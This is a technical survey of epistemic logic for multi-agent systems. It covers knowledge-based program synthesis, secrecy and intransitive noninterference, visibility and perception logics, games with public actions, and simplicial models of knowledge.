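| Any, with two or more agents | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

### Knowledge-based programs

A specification defines what must be true but not how the agents should act. A *knowledge-based program* defines what an agent does based on what the agent knows. For example, Gammie's robot has the program "if you know that you are in the goal region, halt; otherwise do nothing". The conditions in agent i's program depend only on agent i's local state, so the agent can always evaluate them.

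A computer cannot run such a program directly, because the definition is circular. The robot's actions depend on what it knows, and what it knows depends on which runs are possible, which depends on its actions. If agents always know the time, we can work forwards from time 0. The initial states determine what the agents know at time 0, which determines their actions and therefore the possible traces at time 1. These determine what they know at time 1, and so on. The program therefore has essentially one implementation.

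This does not work if agents can lose count of the steps. An agent might then consider a later point possible, and what happens at that point depends on actions the procedure has not yet determined.

Even when a program has a unique implementation, an agent with perfect recall might need unlimited memory to follow it. In 1996 van der Meyden identified two cases where a finite automaton is enough if the program's conditions contain no temporal operators. In one case, agents know only their latest observation and the time. In the other, they have synchronous perfect recall and communicate only by broadcast.

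In the second case, it is not enough that all agents observe the shared state in the same way. As Gammie points out, the environment or the program must also satisfy a further condition. The agent that saw "blank, heads, blank" shows why, because it made a private choice with a hidden effect, and its first and last observations do not reveal what it chose.

Two conditions rule this out. Van der Meyden requires actions to be divided into public and private parts, as Lomuscio and colleagues also do. Gammie's alternative allows hidden effects on the shared state but requires the program to permit at most one action in each situation, so an agent has no private choices during a run. This condition is often easy to check. The robot's program satisfies it because the robot cannot both know and not know that it is in the goal region.

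### Gammie's verified algorithm

In 2011 Gammie published an algorithm that constructs these automata, with a correctness proof checked in Isabelle. In the deterministic broadcast case, each state of agent i's automaton represents two sets of pairs, where each pair consists of an initial state and a possible present state. One set contains the pairs consistent with the common observations so far, and the other contains those also consistent with agent i's private observations. The first set contains the same information as the function f in the model-checking algorithm.

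The algorithm uses these sets to evaluate the conditions in the program and find the agent's action. It then computes the new sets for each observation the agent could make next. If an automaton state for these sets already exists, the algorithm adds a transition to it; otherwise it adds a new state. There are finitely many possible sets, so the algorithm eventually stops.

Gammie ran the algorithm on the variant of the robot example where the robot may stay where it is at any step. The robot's sensor can be off by one. If the robot knows only the time and its latest reading, the resulting automaton in effect halts when the reading is 3 or more. But it can start moving again when the reading drops, and it may keep switching between halting and moving without end.

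With perfect recall, the robot halts permanently once it knows that it is in the goal region. Suppose the reading at time 2 is 3. The robot can only be at position 0, 1 or 2, and only position 2 can give this reading. Position 2 is in the goal region, so the robot halts. If the next reading is 1, the robot remembers the earlier reading and still knows that it is at position 2. A robot with only a clock would consider positions 0 and 1 possible again and would no longer halt.

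Gammie's other example is the muddy children puzzle. After announcing that at least one child is muddy, the parent repeatedly asks who knows whether they are muddy, and all the children answer at the same time. Each child's program is to say "I know" if they know and nothing otherwise. The answers are broadcasts, and each child's initial private state contains the parent's announcement and what the child sees on the other foreheads. These private states are not independent, but the algorithm does not require them to be.

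For three children, the resulting automaton essentially counts the muddy foreheads a child sees and waits that many rounds before saying "I know". If two children are muddy, each muddy child sees one muddy forehead and says nothing in the first round. Each then works out that the other would have known immediately if it had seen no mud, so both know in the second round. The children have to remember the earlier answers, so a clock is not enough.

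Gammie's program lists all the states explicitly, which he describes as quite inefficient. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* instead uses symbolic representations in an extension of the model checker MCK. Its test cases are the muddy children puzzle and a program for choosing a leader in a changing group. *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis* considers a variant of knowledge-based programs designed with the complexity of synthesis in mind, and finds implementations by solving a sequence of model-checking problems on approximations. More recently, *Model Checking and Synthesis for Consensus* has applied model checking and synthesis to agreement protocols, where formulas about knowledge can state exactly when an agent may act.

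## Secrecy of private states

In the last section's synthesis example, agent 3 must never learn one particular bit. Computer security often requires a stronger condition, that one agent learn nothing about another. Researchers also define this condition using local states and observation functions, which lets them state exactly what broadcasting keeps secret.

### Total and synchronous secrecy

In *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, Halpern and O'Neill say that agent j maintains *total secrecy* with respect to agent i if i can never rule out any of j's local states. Formally, for any points x and y, there is a point z where i has the same local state as at x and j has the same local state as at y.

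Total secrecy is usually too strong for systems that run over time. If agents always know the time, i can rule out every local state that j has only at other times. *Synchronous secrecy* therefore requires a z only for points x and y at the same time.

Total secrecy also protects all of j's local state. Many security policies let a high-level agent, High, read the files of a low-level agent, Low. High's local state then depends on Low's, so total secrecy fails even if no information flows from High to Low. The remedy is to choose a function f of High's local state, such as the inputs High has typed, and require only that Low can never rule out any value of f. This requirement is a special case of *nondeducibility*, which Sutherland introduced in 1986.

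Synchronous secrecy can hold only because an agent forgets. Suppose agent i knows at time 0 which of two letters j will receive at time 1, but has forgotten by then. At time 0, j's local state is the same in both runs, and at time 1, i no longer knows which letter j received. Synchronous secrecy therefore holds throughout. Halpern and O'Neill conclude that one should prove secrecy assuming perfect recall, instead of relying on agents to forget.

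### Secrecy in terms of knowledge

Halpern and O'Neill call a formula j-local in an interpreted system if j's local state alone determines whether it is true there. This definition is broader than the earlier one, which was based on a formula's form, because it includes formulas such as "agent j's bit is 0". They prove that j maintains total secrecy with respect to i if and only if, under every valuation, i always considers possible every j-local formula that is true somewhere in the system. In other words, i knows a j-local formula only if it is true everywhere in the system.

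To see why, suppose total secrecy holds and a j-local formula φ is true at a point y. For any point x, there is a point z that i cannot distinguish from x and j cannot distinguish from y. Since φ is j-local, it is true at z, so M_i φ is true at x. Conversely, take any points x and y, and let p be true exactly where j has the same local state as at y. Then p is j-local, so M_i p is true at x, and the required point z exists.

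This version is easy to weaken. For example, a login program has to reveal whether a password is wrong, so its designer can remove that fact from the list of facts to protect.

The definitions do not protect facts that depend on more than j's local state. In one of Halpern and O'Neill's examples, Low receives a signal at most once, and never after High has acted. Low cannot count steps, and High maintains total secrecy, but before any signal arrives, Low knows that if High has already acted, the signal will never come. Halpern and O'Neill say they have not found a case where this kind of leak does harm.

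### Comparison with full systems

For two agents, total secrecy is equivalent to fullness, the condition that every local state of agent 1 occurs together with every local state of agent 2. Let agent 1 have local state l_1 at a point x, and let agent 2 have local state l_2 at a point y. Total secrecy provides a point z where agent 1 has l_1 and agent 2 has l_2, so every pair of local states occurs together. Conversely, if every pair occurs together, such a z exists for any x and y. In a synchronous system, synchronous secrecy means that the global states at each time form a full system.

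With three or more agents, secrecy between every pair is weaker than fullness. Pairwise secrecy holds in the earlier example of three private bits with an even number of 1s, although any two agents together can work out the third agent's bit.

Fullness requires each agent to maintain total secrecy with respect to the group of all the others, treated as a single agent whose local state combines theirs. If this holds, we can start from any global state and reach every combination of local states by changing one agent's state at a time.

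The axiom WD allows agents to share information, so it does not test for secrecy. WD is valid in the earlier example where both card players see a red or green light, even though each player knows which colour the other sees.

### What broadcasting preserves

Halpern and O'Neill also define secrecy relative to what an agent is allowed to learn. For each point x, let C(x) be a set of points that includes every point agent i considers possible at x. At x, agent i is allowed to rule out the points outside C(x). Agent j maintains *C-secrecy* with respect to i if, for every x and every y in C(x), there is a point z where i has the same local state as at x and j has the same local state as at y.

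Let C(x) contain all points with the same public record as x. Lomuscio and colleagues proved that, in a homogeneous broadcast environment with synchronous perfect recall, the traces with a given public record form a product. Therefore z always exists, and every agent maintains C-secrecy with respect to every other agent.

Agent i therefore knows a j-local formula exactly when the formula is true after every trace with the current public record. An outsider who knew the environment and the protocols but had seen only the public record would know the same j-local formulas. Even if all the other agents pooled their information, they would learn nothing more about j's local state, because the product includes every agent.

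For example, suppose agents 1 and 2 each hold a private bit, all four combinations are possible, and agent 1 announces its bit. The table shows which local states can occur together after the announcement.

| | Agent 2 holds 0, heard 0 | Agent 2 holds 1, heard 0 | Agent 2 holds 0, heard 1 | Agent 2 holds 1, heard 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 holds 0** | possible | possible | impossible | impossible |
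| **Agent 1 holds 1** | impossible | impossible | possible | possible |

Synchronous secrecy fails because agent 2 now knows agent 1's bit. But for each announcement, all the remaining pairs are possible, so agent 2 has learned only what any listener would learn. Agent 1 has learned nothing about agent 2's bit.

All this requires independence at the start, which the agents in the synthesis example lacked because two of them shared a key.

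The outsider also has to know the protocols. If agent 1 has two harmless-looking public actions, its protocol can use one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. An outsider who sees the action can then learn the bit only if they know the protocol.

### Collusion between High and Low

Keeping High's inputs secret does not stop High from deliberately leaking information, for example through a Trojan horse program that Low has planted on High's side. Halpern and O'Neill describe a system that shows High a random bit y at each step. At the next step High enters a bit, and Low sees 0 if the entry equals y and 1 if it differs. Since High knows y, it can choose which bit Low sees.

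Whatever Low sees, High could have entered either bit, so High's inputs are secret. But High can still send Low any bit x by entering 0 if y equals x and 1 otherwise, because Low sees x in both cases.

In 1990 Wittbold and Johnson responded to such examples with *nondeducibility on strategies*, which requires that Low can never rule out any protocol High might be following. The system above fails this test, because Low can rule out the protocol "always send 0" if it sees 1. Halpern and O'Neill show that if High's local state includes its protocol, this requirement is synchronous secrecy for that part of the local state.

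Van der Meyden and Wilke instead let High and Low agree on their protocols in advance. High observes everything Low observes, plus some private information. Let p be a fact that depends only on this private information and that no action can change. Low eventually learns whether p is true if

F(K_L p ∨ K_L ¬p),

where F means "eventually", like ◇ in the last section. Van der Meyden and Wilke ask whether some joint protocol makes this formula true on every run, a property they call *strong deducibility on strategies*. Wittbold and Johnson's notion corresponds to the formula being true on at least one run, with Low only watching and having no choice of protocol.

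In the system with the random bits, let p be "High's secret bit is 0". High can send the secret bit as soon as it has seen its first random bit, so the formula is true on every run. Suppose instead that the environment can blank Low's screen at any step. If High keeps resending the bit, Low learns it as soon as the screen works, but in some runs the screen stays blank forever. The formula is therefore true on some runs but not all.

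The absence of strong deducibility should therefore not reassure a designer too much. It means that no method of collusion is certain to work, but one might still work on most runs. Strong deducibility is nevertheless decidable, because Low is the only agent whose knowledge the formula involves.

### Noninterference and state-observed machines

Another approach to security is to check whether one agent's actions can affect what another observes. *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (2013) uses *state-observed machines*, which have the form ⟨S, s_0, A, step, obs, dom⟩. S is the set of states, s_0 is the initial state and A is the set of actions. Each action a belongs to one agent, dom(a), and step(s, a) is the state that results from performing a in s. Agent u observes obs(s, u) in state s.

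For each agent u, obs thus gives an observation function of the same kind as O_i in an environment. But agents act one at a time, there is only one initial state, and each action has a single result. The sequence of actions determines everything else, so agents can be uncertain only about what the others have done.

In Goguen and Meseguer's 1982 definition, a system is secure if each agent's observation depends only on its own actions and those of agents who may affect it directly. One checks this by deleting all other actions from the sequence and confirming that the observation stays the same. The definition does not divide the state into private parts. A separate policy specifies whose actions may affect whom, and u ↣ v means that u may affect v.

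This definition is too strict for some policies. Suppose H ↣ D ↣ L, where D is a *downgrader* that decides which of H's secrets to release to L. H must not affect L directly. The definition deletes every action of H, so L must never learn what H did, even after D has released it.

Haigh and Young therefore proposed in 1987 to keep an action if the policy allows a chain of effects from it to L through later actions. This rule reduces the sequence h d h, where H acts before and after D, to h d. L may learn about H's first action, which D could pass on, but not about the second. In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992), Rushby argued that their definition was the appropriate one for such policies.

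### Order of events and distributed knowledge

If information can reach an agent only through certain other agents, then whatever the agent knows about the outside world should be distributed knowledge among those others. Van der Meyden (2008), in *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge*, uses this idea to show that Haigh and Young's definition is too permissive.

His example has two high-level agents, H1 and H2, each with its own downgrader, so H1 ↣ D1 ↣ L and H2 ↣ D2 ↣ L. Each agent observes exactly the sequence that Haigh and Young's rule keeps for it, so the system is secure by their definition. The table compares two sequences of actions.

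| | h1 h2 d1 d2 | h2 h1 d1 d2 |
|---|---|---|
| What D1 sees and does | Sees h1, then performs d1 | The same |
| What D2 sees and does | Sees h2, then performs d2 | The same |
| What L observes at the end | h1 h2 d1 d2 | h2 h1 d1 d2 |

After the first sequence, L knows that H1 acted before H2. D1 and D2 do not have distributed knowledge of this, even with asynchronous perfect recall, because neither can distinguish the two sequences. L has therefore learned something that D1 and D2, its only permitted sources, could not have told it.

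One objection to the distributed knowledge test is that it rejects some acceptable systems. Suppose L1 and L2 may both affect H, and H sees every action. H knows which of them acted first, but L1 and L2 could not work this out by pooling what they know. Nothing is wrong with this, since H may observe both agents' actions directly. Van der Meyden accepts the objection and defines a variant of distributed knowledge in which the group also learns the order of its members' actions. This system passes the test under the variant, but the earlier one, where D1 acts before D2 in both sequences, still fails.

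His alternative, *TA-security*, limits what each action can transmit. When an agent acts, every agent it may affect can learn that the action took place, along with whatever the acting agent was permitted to know at that moment. In the example, D1 can pass on h1 and D2 can pass on h2, but neither can pass on the order of h1 and h2, so the system is not TA-secure. A stricter version, *TO-security*, lets agents transmit only what they have observed. Unlike TA-security, it rules out forwarding an email attachment without opening it.

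Van der Meyden proves that both definitions support the original idea if the policy has no cycles. Anything an agent knows about other agents is then distributed knowledge among the agents that may affect it, in a sense that depends on the definition. For TO-security, the group pools what each member had observed by the time of its latest action, together with the order of the members' actions. For TA-security, the group pools what each member was permitted to know by that time.

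The converse fails for these notions. A system can pass the test and still let L learn whether L's action came before H's, because this fact involves L as well as the other agents. To characterise security exactly, van der Meyden also has to include facts about how the other agents' actions are interleaved with the agent's own.

The choice of definition has practical consequences. According to *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016), several large projects have formally verified policies of this kind for separation kernels, the small operating-system cores that keep programs apart. Van der Meyden (2015) shows that Rushby's step-by-step proof conditions are sound and complete for TA-security, so proving that a system meets them also proves this stronger property. *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference*, by Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues, shows that a program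 can check a finite system for TA-security in polynomial time, whereas TO-security is undecidable. *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems*, by Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang, extends TA-security to systems where an action can have several results.

### Possibility and probability

All the definitions so far consider only what is possible, so they can count a serious leak as perfect secrecy. In Halpern and O'Neill's example, Bob types one of n equally likely words and the system shows it to Alice. With a small probability ε, a cosmic ray strikes and Alice sees a random word instead. Whatever she sees, Bob could have typed any word, so synchronous secrecy holds. But if Alice sees the word x, the probability that Bob typed x is

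1 − ε(n − 1)/n.

With 1,000 words and ε = 0.01, this probability rises from 0.1% to about 99%.

Halpern and O'Neill therefore define *probabilistic synchronous secrecy*. At each time, the probability that i assigns to each of j's local states must be the same whatever i's own local state is. If both agents' probabilities come from a common prior, this means that their local states at each time are statistically independent, so secrecy in one direction implies secrecy in the other.

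Even if nobody knows how likely Bob is to type each word, one can compare how likely Alice's observation is for each word he might have typed. She sees x with probability 0.99001 if Bob typed x, and 0.00001 if he typed any other word. Seeing x is therefore strong evidence that Bob typed x, however likely he was to type it. Halpern and O'Neill prove that an agent gets no such evidence about the others' initial choices exactly when those choices remain secret under every prior that makes them independent of the agent's own.

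Like the other definitions, homogeneity doesn't restrict how probable each combination of private states is. Two private bits can occur in all four combinations and still be equal 99% of the time, so each agent is almost sure of the other's bit before anyone has acted.

Broadcasting preserves probabilistic independence between agents if their initial private states are independent and every agent, including agent 0, makes its random choices independently, with probabilities that depend only on its own local state. The probability of a history of states and actions is then a product with one factor for each agent. Each factor depends only on that agent's initial private state, its internal actions and the public record. The agents' local states are therefore still independent given the public record.

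For example, suppose agent 1's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and agent 1 announces it correctly 99% of the time. If agent 1 announces "0", both values remain possible, but agent 2 and an outsider who has seen only the public record can each be 99% sure that the bit is 0.

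## Other ways to separate private from visible information

In a broadcast environment, an agent sees every external action and its own private state, and nothing else. Other frameworks separate private from visible information differently, which changes which situations they can represent and which laws of knowledge hold.

### Visibility, perception and knowledge

An observation function does not show whether an agent misses a fact because the fact is hidden or because the agent's senses are too weak. Wooldridge and Lomuscio (1999) separated these two cases in a logic with three operators. Vφ means φ is visible to the agent, Sφ means the agent perceives φ, and Kφ means the agent knows φ.

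The operators get their meaning from a model of an agent in an environment with a set E of states:

- A visibility function vis maps each environment state e to the set vis(e) of states that the agent could not tell apart from e even with perfect senses. These sets divide E into separate groups.
- A perception function see maps each of these groups to a percept, which is what the agent's senses deliver.
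- The agent's next local state depends on its present local state and its percept.

Vφ is true if φ holds at every global state whose environment state is in vis(e). Sφ is true if φ holds at every global state that gives the same percept, and Kφ is true if φ holds at every global state where the agent has the same local state. The combination see(vis(e)) is an observation function of the kind used so far.

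Suppose a warehouse robot faces a lamp and a closed box. The lamp repeats a cycle of off, red and green, starting with off at time 0 and changing at each time step. The box is either always full or always empty. Its lid hides the contents, so vis groups states by the colour of the lamp. The robot has a black-and-white camera that shows only whether the lamp is on, and it remembers all its percepts. At time 1, with a full box, the three operators give different results.

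| Fact | Visible | Perceived | Known |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp is on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The lamp is red | Yes | No | Yes |
| The box is full | No | No | No |

The robot knows that the lamp is red because it has perceived "off" and then "on", and red always comes first. If it remembered only its latest percept, it would not know the colour.

Wooldridge and Lomuscio point out that the relations between what is true, visible, perceived and known correspond to properties of an agent's architecture. In the model above, they correspond as follows.

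| Formula | When it is valid |
|---|---|
| Sφ → Vφ | Always, because the percept depends only on vis(e) |
| Vφ → Sφ | When different visibility groups always give different percepts |
| Sφ → Kφ | When the agent's local state determines its present percept |
| Kφ → Sφ | When the present percept determines the agent's local state |

The formula Vφ → Sφ fails for the robot because the lamp is visibly red and the robot does not perceive this. A colour camera would make the formula valid. But no camera would show the robot what is in the box, since the lid limits what is visible. The designer would have to change the environment instead, for example by fitting a glass lid. An observation function alone would show the designer which states the robot cannot distinguish, but not which repair would help.

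An agent can also know things that are not visible to it. If the robot had watched someone fill and close the box, it would know that the box was full, although this was no longer visible. Therefore, Kφ → Vφ is not valid in general.

With several agents, each can have its own visibility and perception functions. An agent's private information is then the facts about the environment visible only to that agent, plus whatever its local state retains. A broadcast environment is a special case in which agents perceive everything visible to them, so Vφ ↔ Sφ is valid.

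Later work on the logic was mainly technical. In *A Logic of Visibility, Perception, and Knowledge*, Wooldridge and Lomuscio (2000) gave completeness and correspondence results, which match axioms with conditions on the models. In *Logic of visibility, perception, and knowledge and admissible inference rules*, Golovanov, Kosheleva and Rybakov (2005) studied which inference rules one can add to an extension of the logic without producing new theorems.

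### Observable variables

A simpler approach is to describe the state by a list of true-or-false variables and to specify which ones each agent sees. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* do this. AP is the set of all atomic propositions, AP_a is the set that agent a can observe, and σ is the set of propositions that are true at a given step. The observation function is

obs_a(σ) = σ ∩ AP_a.

For example, suppose the propositions are p, r and e, where e means that an error has occurred, and agent a observes only p and r. If only p and e are true, the agent observes {p}, as it would without the error. If only e is true, it observes the empty set. An agent's private information is the truth values of the propositions that only it observes.

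The notes use the abbreviation W_a φ for K_a φ ∨ K_a ¬φ, which means that agent a knows whether φ is true. If a observes p, then

W_a p

is valid. Any two points that a cannot distinguish have the same present observation, so p is true at both or false at both. The argument works for every recall rule in which the local state includes the latest observation.

W_a p is not a law of knowledge in the sense of S5_n, because it can fail when another formula is substituted for p. For example, if a does not observe q, W_a q may be false, depending on which combinations of values are possible.

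Suppose there are only two variables, p and q. The agent observes p but not q, and its local state is just its present observation. The table shows what the agent knows about q for three sets of allowed states.

| Allowed states | When p is true | When p is false |
|---|---|---|
| All four combinations | Does not know whether q | Does not know whether q |
| All except "p true, q false" | Knows q | Does not know whether q |
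| Only those where p and q have the same value | Knows q | Knows ¬q |

The observation function is the same in every row. In the second row, the agent learns that q is true whenever p is true, but it never learns that q is false. This asymmetry matters for secrecy. The notes define an event as *opaque* if the observer never knows that it has occurred, even if the observer sometimes knows that it has *not* occurred. The falsity of q is therefore opaque in the second row.

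If the observer remembers past observations, the allowed sequences of states matter too, as in the earlier example of an unseen fault that the observer discovers when a light later turns red.

Monitoring programs, which watch a running system for violations of a requirement, have the same limits. In the notes, a monitor reports "true" if the observer knows the requirement holds, "false" if the observer knows it does not, and "?" otherwise. Classical runtime monitoring assumes nothing about the system, so it treats every sequence of events as possible. An observer then learns nothing about propositions it cannot see, as in the first row of the table.

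Agents can also know whether others know something. In one of the notes' examples, a hidden proposition h is either true or false during the first three steps. Agent a observes only r and agent b observes only s. At step 2, r is true in both cases, and at step 3, s is true exactly if h is. At step 3 the following is therefore true:

K_a W_b h ∧ ¬W_a h.

Agent b knows whether h is true. If s does not appear, b learns from the empty observation that h is false. Agent a sees the same thing in both cases, but it knows how the system works, so it knows that b knows whether h is true.

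MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems developed at Imperial College London, also describes states by variables, which can have more than two values. Each agent has its own variables, and the environment has variables that the modeller can make visible to all agents or only to some. An agent's local state consists of the current values of the variables it can see, so it includes information about the past only if one of those variables stores it.

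In MCMAS, the rule that updates one agent's variables can refer to the actions of any other agent and of the environment. Agents do not automatically see any actions and learn of them only through the variables that the actions affect. The receiver's variable can therefore change when the sender sends a bit and the channel delivers it, without the sender seeing whether this has happened. This makes it easy to model the sender and receiver, who do not form a broadcast environment.

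If each agent observes a fixed list of variables, everyone knows who can see what. If W_a p is valid, then so is K_b W_a p, for any agent b. This approach therefore cannot model a card game in which a player shows a card to one opponent while another wonders whether this has happened.

Some logics therefore let visibility change. In van der Hoek, Iliev and Wooldridge's *A Logic of Revelation and Concealment*, each agent perceives some of the Boolean variables, and actions can reveal or conceal them. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (2022) adds a proposition vis(v, a), meaning that agent a sees the value of v. Each agent controls certain variables and can make them visible or invisible to other agents, but it can't hide them from itself.

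When visibility can change, W_b v is no longer valid for a fixed list of variables v. If agents can always tell which variables they see, vis(v, b) → W_b v is valid instead. Visibility is part of the state, so an agent can be uncertain about it. The operator for changing observational power, by contrast, requires all switches to be public.

### Game structures in which all actions are public

Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, in *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions*, a paper from 2017, restrict what agents see of each other's actions but place no restriction on what they see of the state. A *concurrent game structure* has a set of states, some of them initial, and a set of actions for each agent. A function δ gives the next state δ(s, J) for each state s and joint action J, and each agent a has an equivalence relation ~_a between states it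 cannot distinguish. The structure has only public actions if the following holds for every agent a, all states s and s′, and all joint actions J and J′:

if s ~_a s′ and J ≠ J′, then a can distinguish δ(s, J) from δ(s′, J′).

One way to satisfy this condition is to store the latest joint action in the state and let everyone see it.

Private information comes entirely from the initial state. Since δ is a function, the initial state and the sequence of joint actions determine the whole history. Agents with synchronous perfect recall know the sequence of actions, so they can be uncertain only about the initial state. As they observe more, the set of initial states they consider possible can shrink but never grow.

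In these structures, a player can draw a card from a face-down deck. The order of the deck is part of the initial state, everyone sees that the player has drawn, and only the player sees the card. The broadcast environments of Lomuscio and colleagues exclude such a draw, but they allow a player to swap cards secretly, which is impossible if all actions are public. Belardinelli and colleagues compare their structures with van der Meyden and Wilke's version of broadcast environments and conclude that neither class contains the other.

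The initial states can be any set, including hands dealt from a single deck, so public actions do not make the axiom WD valid. Any finite model of S5_n can serve as the set of initial states of a game in which nothing ever happens, so these structures add no general law about knowledge at a single moment. However, they guarantee that the latest joint action is common knowledge.

### What agents can achieve with public actions

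Public actions make questions about strategy decidable. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that the agents in group A have a joint strategy that makes ψ true whatever the other agents do. Each agent's strategy must choose the same action after any two histories that the agent cannot distinguish. For agents with perfect recall and incomplete information, no program can decide such formulas in general, even for three agents and the single formula ⟨⟨{1, 2}⟩⟩□p, which means that agents 1 and 2 can keep p true forever.

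If all actions are public, the problem is decidable for a much richer language with strategic and temporal operators and individual, common and distributed knowledge. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that it is 2EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it can be solved in doubly exponential time and is at least as hard as every other problem that can be. The problem is also 2EXPTIME-complete for the strategic language without knowledge when agents see the whole state, so private initial information does not increase the complexity at this level.

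For each formula φ and initial state s, the procedure constructs a finite automaton that reads a sequence of joint actions and accepts it if φ is true after those actions from s. The automaton for K_a φ runs the automata for φ from all initial states in parallel. It also tracks which initial states agent a has not ruled out, and accepts if the automata for all of these states accept.

For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, a strategy maps each sequence of public actions to a function from initial states to an agent's next action. Van der Meyden and Wilke's single agent c chose similar functions. The procedure then uses automata on infinite trees to determine whether a successful strategy exists. If one does, so does one that needs only finite memory.

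An agent can have a successful strategy without knowing which strategy it is. Suppose a safe opens only if an agent enters the right digit, 0 or 1, at the first attempt, and the agent does not know which is right. On what Belardinelli and colleagues call the objective reading, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩◇open is true whichever digit is right, because either "enter 0" or "enter 1" will open the safe. On the subjective reading, one strategy must work from every history that some member of the group considers possible, so the formula is false. Their decidability result covers both readings.

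Knowledge and strategies interact less in this logic than in van der Meyden and Wilke's synthesis problem. In the game logic, K_a φ holds only if φ is true after every history of the structure that a cannot distinguish from the actual one, including histories in which the other agents follow different strategies. An agent therefore does not know the other agents' strategies, even when it can see all their actions.

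In the earlier synthesis example with a shared key, agent 2 could decode agent 1's announcement because it knew the protocol. In the corresponding game structure, agent 1 could have made any announcement whatever the secret bit was, so agent 2 never learns the bit. The formula

⟨⟨{1, 2, 3}⟩⟩◇(K_2 p ∨ K_2 ¬p)

is false, although the same goal is realizable in van der Meyden and Wilke's sense. Belardinelli and colleagues write that their language can express the synthesis problem, but their restatement of it also evaluates knowledge over all histories, and so changes the problem.

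The difference also affects their version of the muddy children puzzle. They say that the father alone has a strategy by which every child eventually learns whether it is muddy. At step i, he announces "at least one of you is muddy" if and only if child i is muddy. The children can decode these announcements if they know the strategy. But the model lets the father make any announcement in any state, so under the definition of K_a a child learns nothing from what he says. A modeller can make truthful announcements informative by having every false announcement lead to a state that all the children recognise as an error.

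Later papers extend the decidability result. Strategy logic can refer to individual strategies, so it can express that a combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. In *Verification of multi-agent systems with public actions against strategy logic*, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues prove that model checking for this logic is decidable if all actions are public. An earlier paper by Belardinelli and colleagues combined strategy logic with knowledge and found the problem decidable but nonelementary. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) relax the requirement that all actions be public in *Decidable Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Bounded Private Actions*, which allows private actions within a bound.

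### Simplicial models

Most of the models so far start from global states and then specify what each agent can distinguish. *Simplicial models* start from local states and build global states out of them, which gives a system of knowledge a geometric shape. *Knowledge and simplicial complexes* (van Ditmarsch, Goubault and colleagues, 2020) surveys this approach, which grew out of the use of topology in distributed computing.

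Each local state of each agent is a vertex, coloured to show which agent it belongs to. A *simplicial complex* is a collection of non-empty finite sets of vertices that contains every non-empty subset of each of its members. No set in the collection contains two vertices of the same colour, because an agent cannot be in two local states at once. The largest sets, called *facets*, are the global states. The facets are edges with two agents, triangles with three, and tetrahedra with four.

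Two global states are indistinguishable to agent a if they share a's vertex:

K_a φ is true at facet X if and only if φ is true at every facet Y that has the same a-coloured vertex as X.

Without acknowledgements, the sender and receiver have five local states, which are the vertices, and four global states, which are the edges. The edges form a line in the order g2, g1, g3, g4. Edges g2 and g1 share the sender's vertex "0", g1 and g3 share the receiver's vertex "nothing yet", and g3 and g4 share the sender's vertex "1". A fact is common knowledge at an edge if it is true at every edge reachable from there through shared vertices. Since the line connects edges where the bit is 0 to edges where it is 1, the bit's value is not common knowledge.

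Distributed knowledge also has a geometric meaning. With three agents, if two triangles share an edge, the two agents at its ends cannot tell the triangles apart even by pooling their information. If the triangles share only one vertex, that vertex's agent can tell them apart by pooling information with either of the other agents.

### The locality axiom

In the usual version of these models, each atomic proposition p_a belongs to one agent a, and the vertices of that agent carry the information about whether it is true. This makes the *locality axiom* valid:

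K_a p_a ∨ K_a ¬p_a.

The agent knows whether p_a is true because p_a has the same value in every facet that contains the agent's vertex. Locality is the same principle as W_a p for an observed variable, but here it applies to every atomic proposition, so no atom can describe something that no agent sees.

An atom can belong to an agent other than the one it describes. In the muddy children puzzle, the atom "child 3 is muddy" can belong to child 1 or child 2, who can both see child 3's forehead, but not to child 3, who does not know whether it is true.

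Locality excludes the coin under the cup, because neither agent's local state determines how the coin landed. Each agent has only one local state, so the complex would represent both outcomes as the same facet. In a simplicial model of this kind, the local states always determine the global state, which makes φ → Dφ valid. *A Simplicial Complex Model for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2018) proves that complexes in which every facet includes all agents correspond exactly to frames with this property.

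An atom such as "both players hold card 3" is not local either, because neither player can see the other's hand. The language can express this as a conjunction of two atoms, one for each player. *Simplicial Models for the Epistemic Logic of Faulty Agents* (2023) instead attaches atomic propositions to global states. A single atom can then describe several agents, the locality axiom is no longer valid, and the class of models is strictly larger.

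### A complex with every combination of local states

Suppose each agent receives a private bit and knows nothing about the others' bits. With two agents, the complex has four vertices and four edges, which form a square. With three agents, it has six vertices and eight triangles, which form the surface of an octahedron. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues note that the complex for n + 1 agents is an n-dimensional sphere.

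A complex that contains every combination of local states represents a hypercube system, so all the theorems of S5WD_n are valid in it.

The number of global states does not determine the shape. The muddy children puzzle with three children has eight triangles, like the octahedron, but twelve vertices instead of six. Each vertex belongs to two triangles because a child is uncertain only about its own forehead, while each vertex of the octahedron belongs to four because an agent is uncertain about the other two bits.

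For two agents, Catach's axiom also has a geometric form. Whenever three edges form a path through four different vertices, a fourth edge must join the ends of the path, completing a square. The square for two private bits satisfies this condition. If two players each draw one card from a single deck of three, the six possible deals form a hexagon. The axiom fails there because no edge joins the ends of a three-edge path.

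If agent 1 announces its bit to both other agents, the octahedron splits into two separate pieces, one for each possible announcement. Each piece consists of four triangles around agent 1's vertex and contains every combination of the local states that remain possible. This is the geometric form of the result that a homogeneous broadcast system consists of one product for each public record.

Unreliable communication can have a different effect, as in an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues where three agents send each other their inputs and some may fail to hear others. A mesh of smaller triangles replaces each original triangle, and the complex stays in one piece. In distributed computing, such preserved features of the shape determine which problems the agents can solve.

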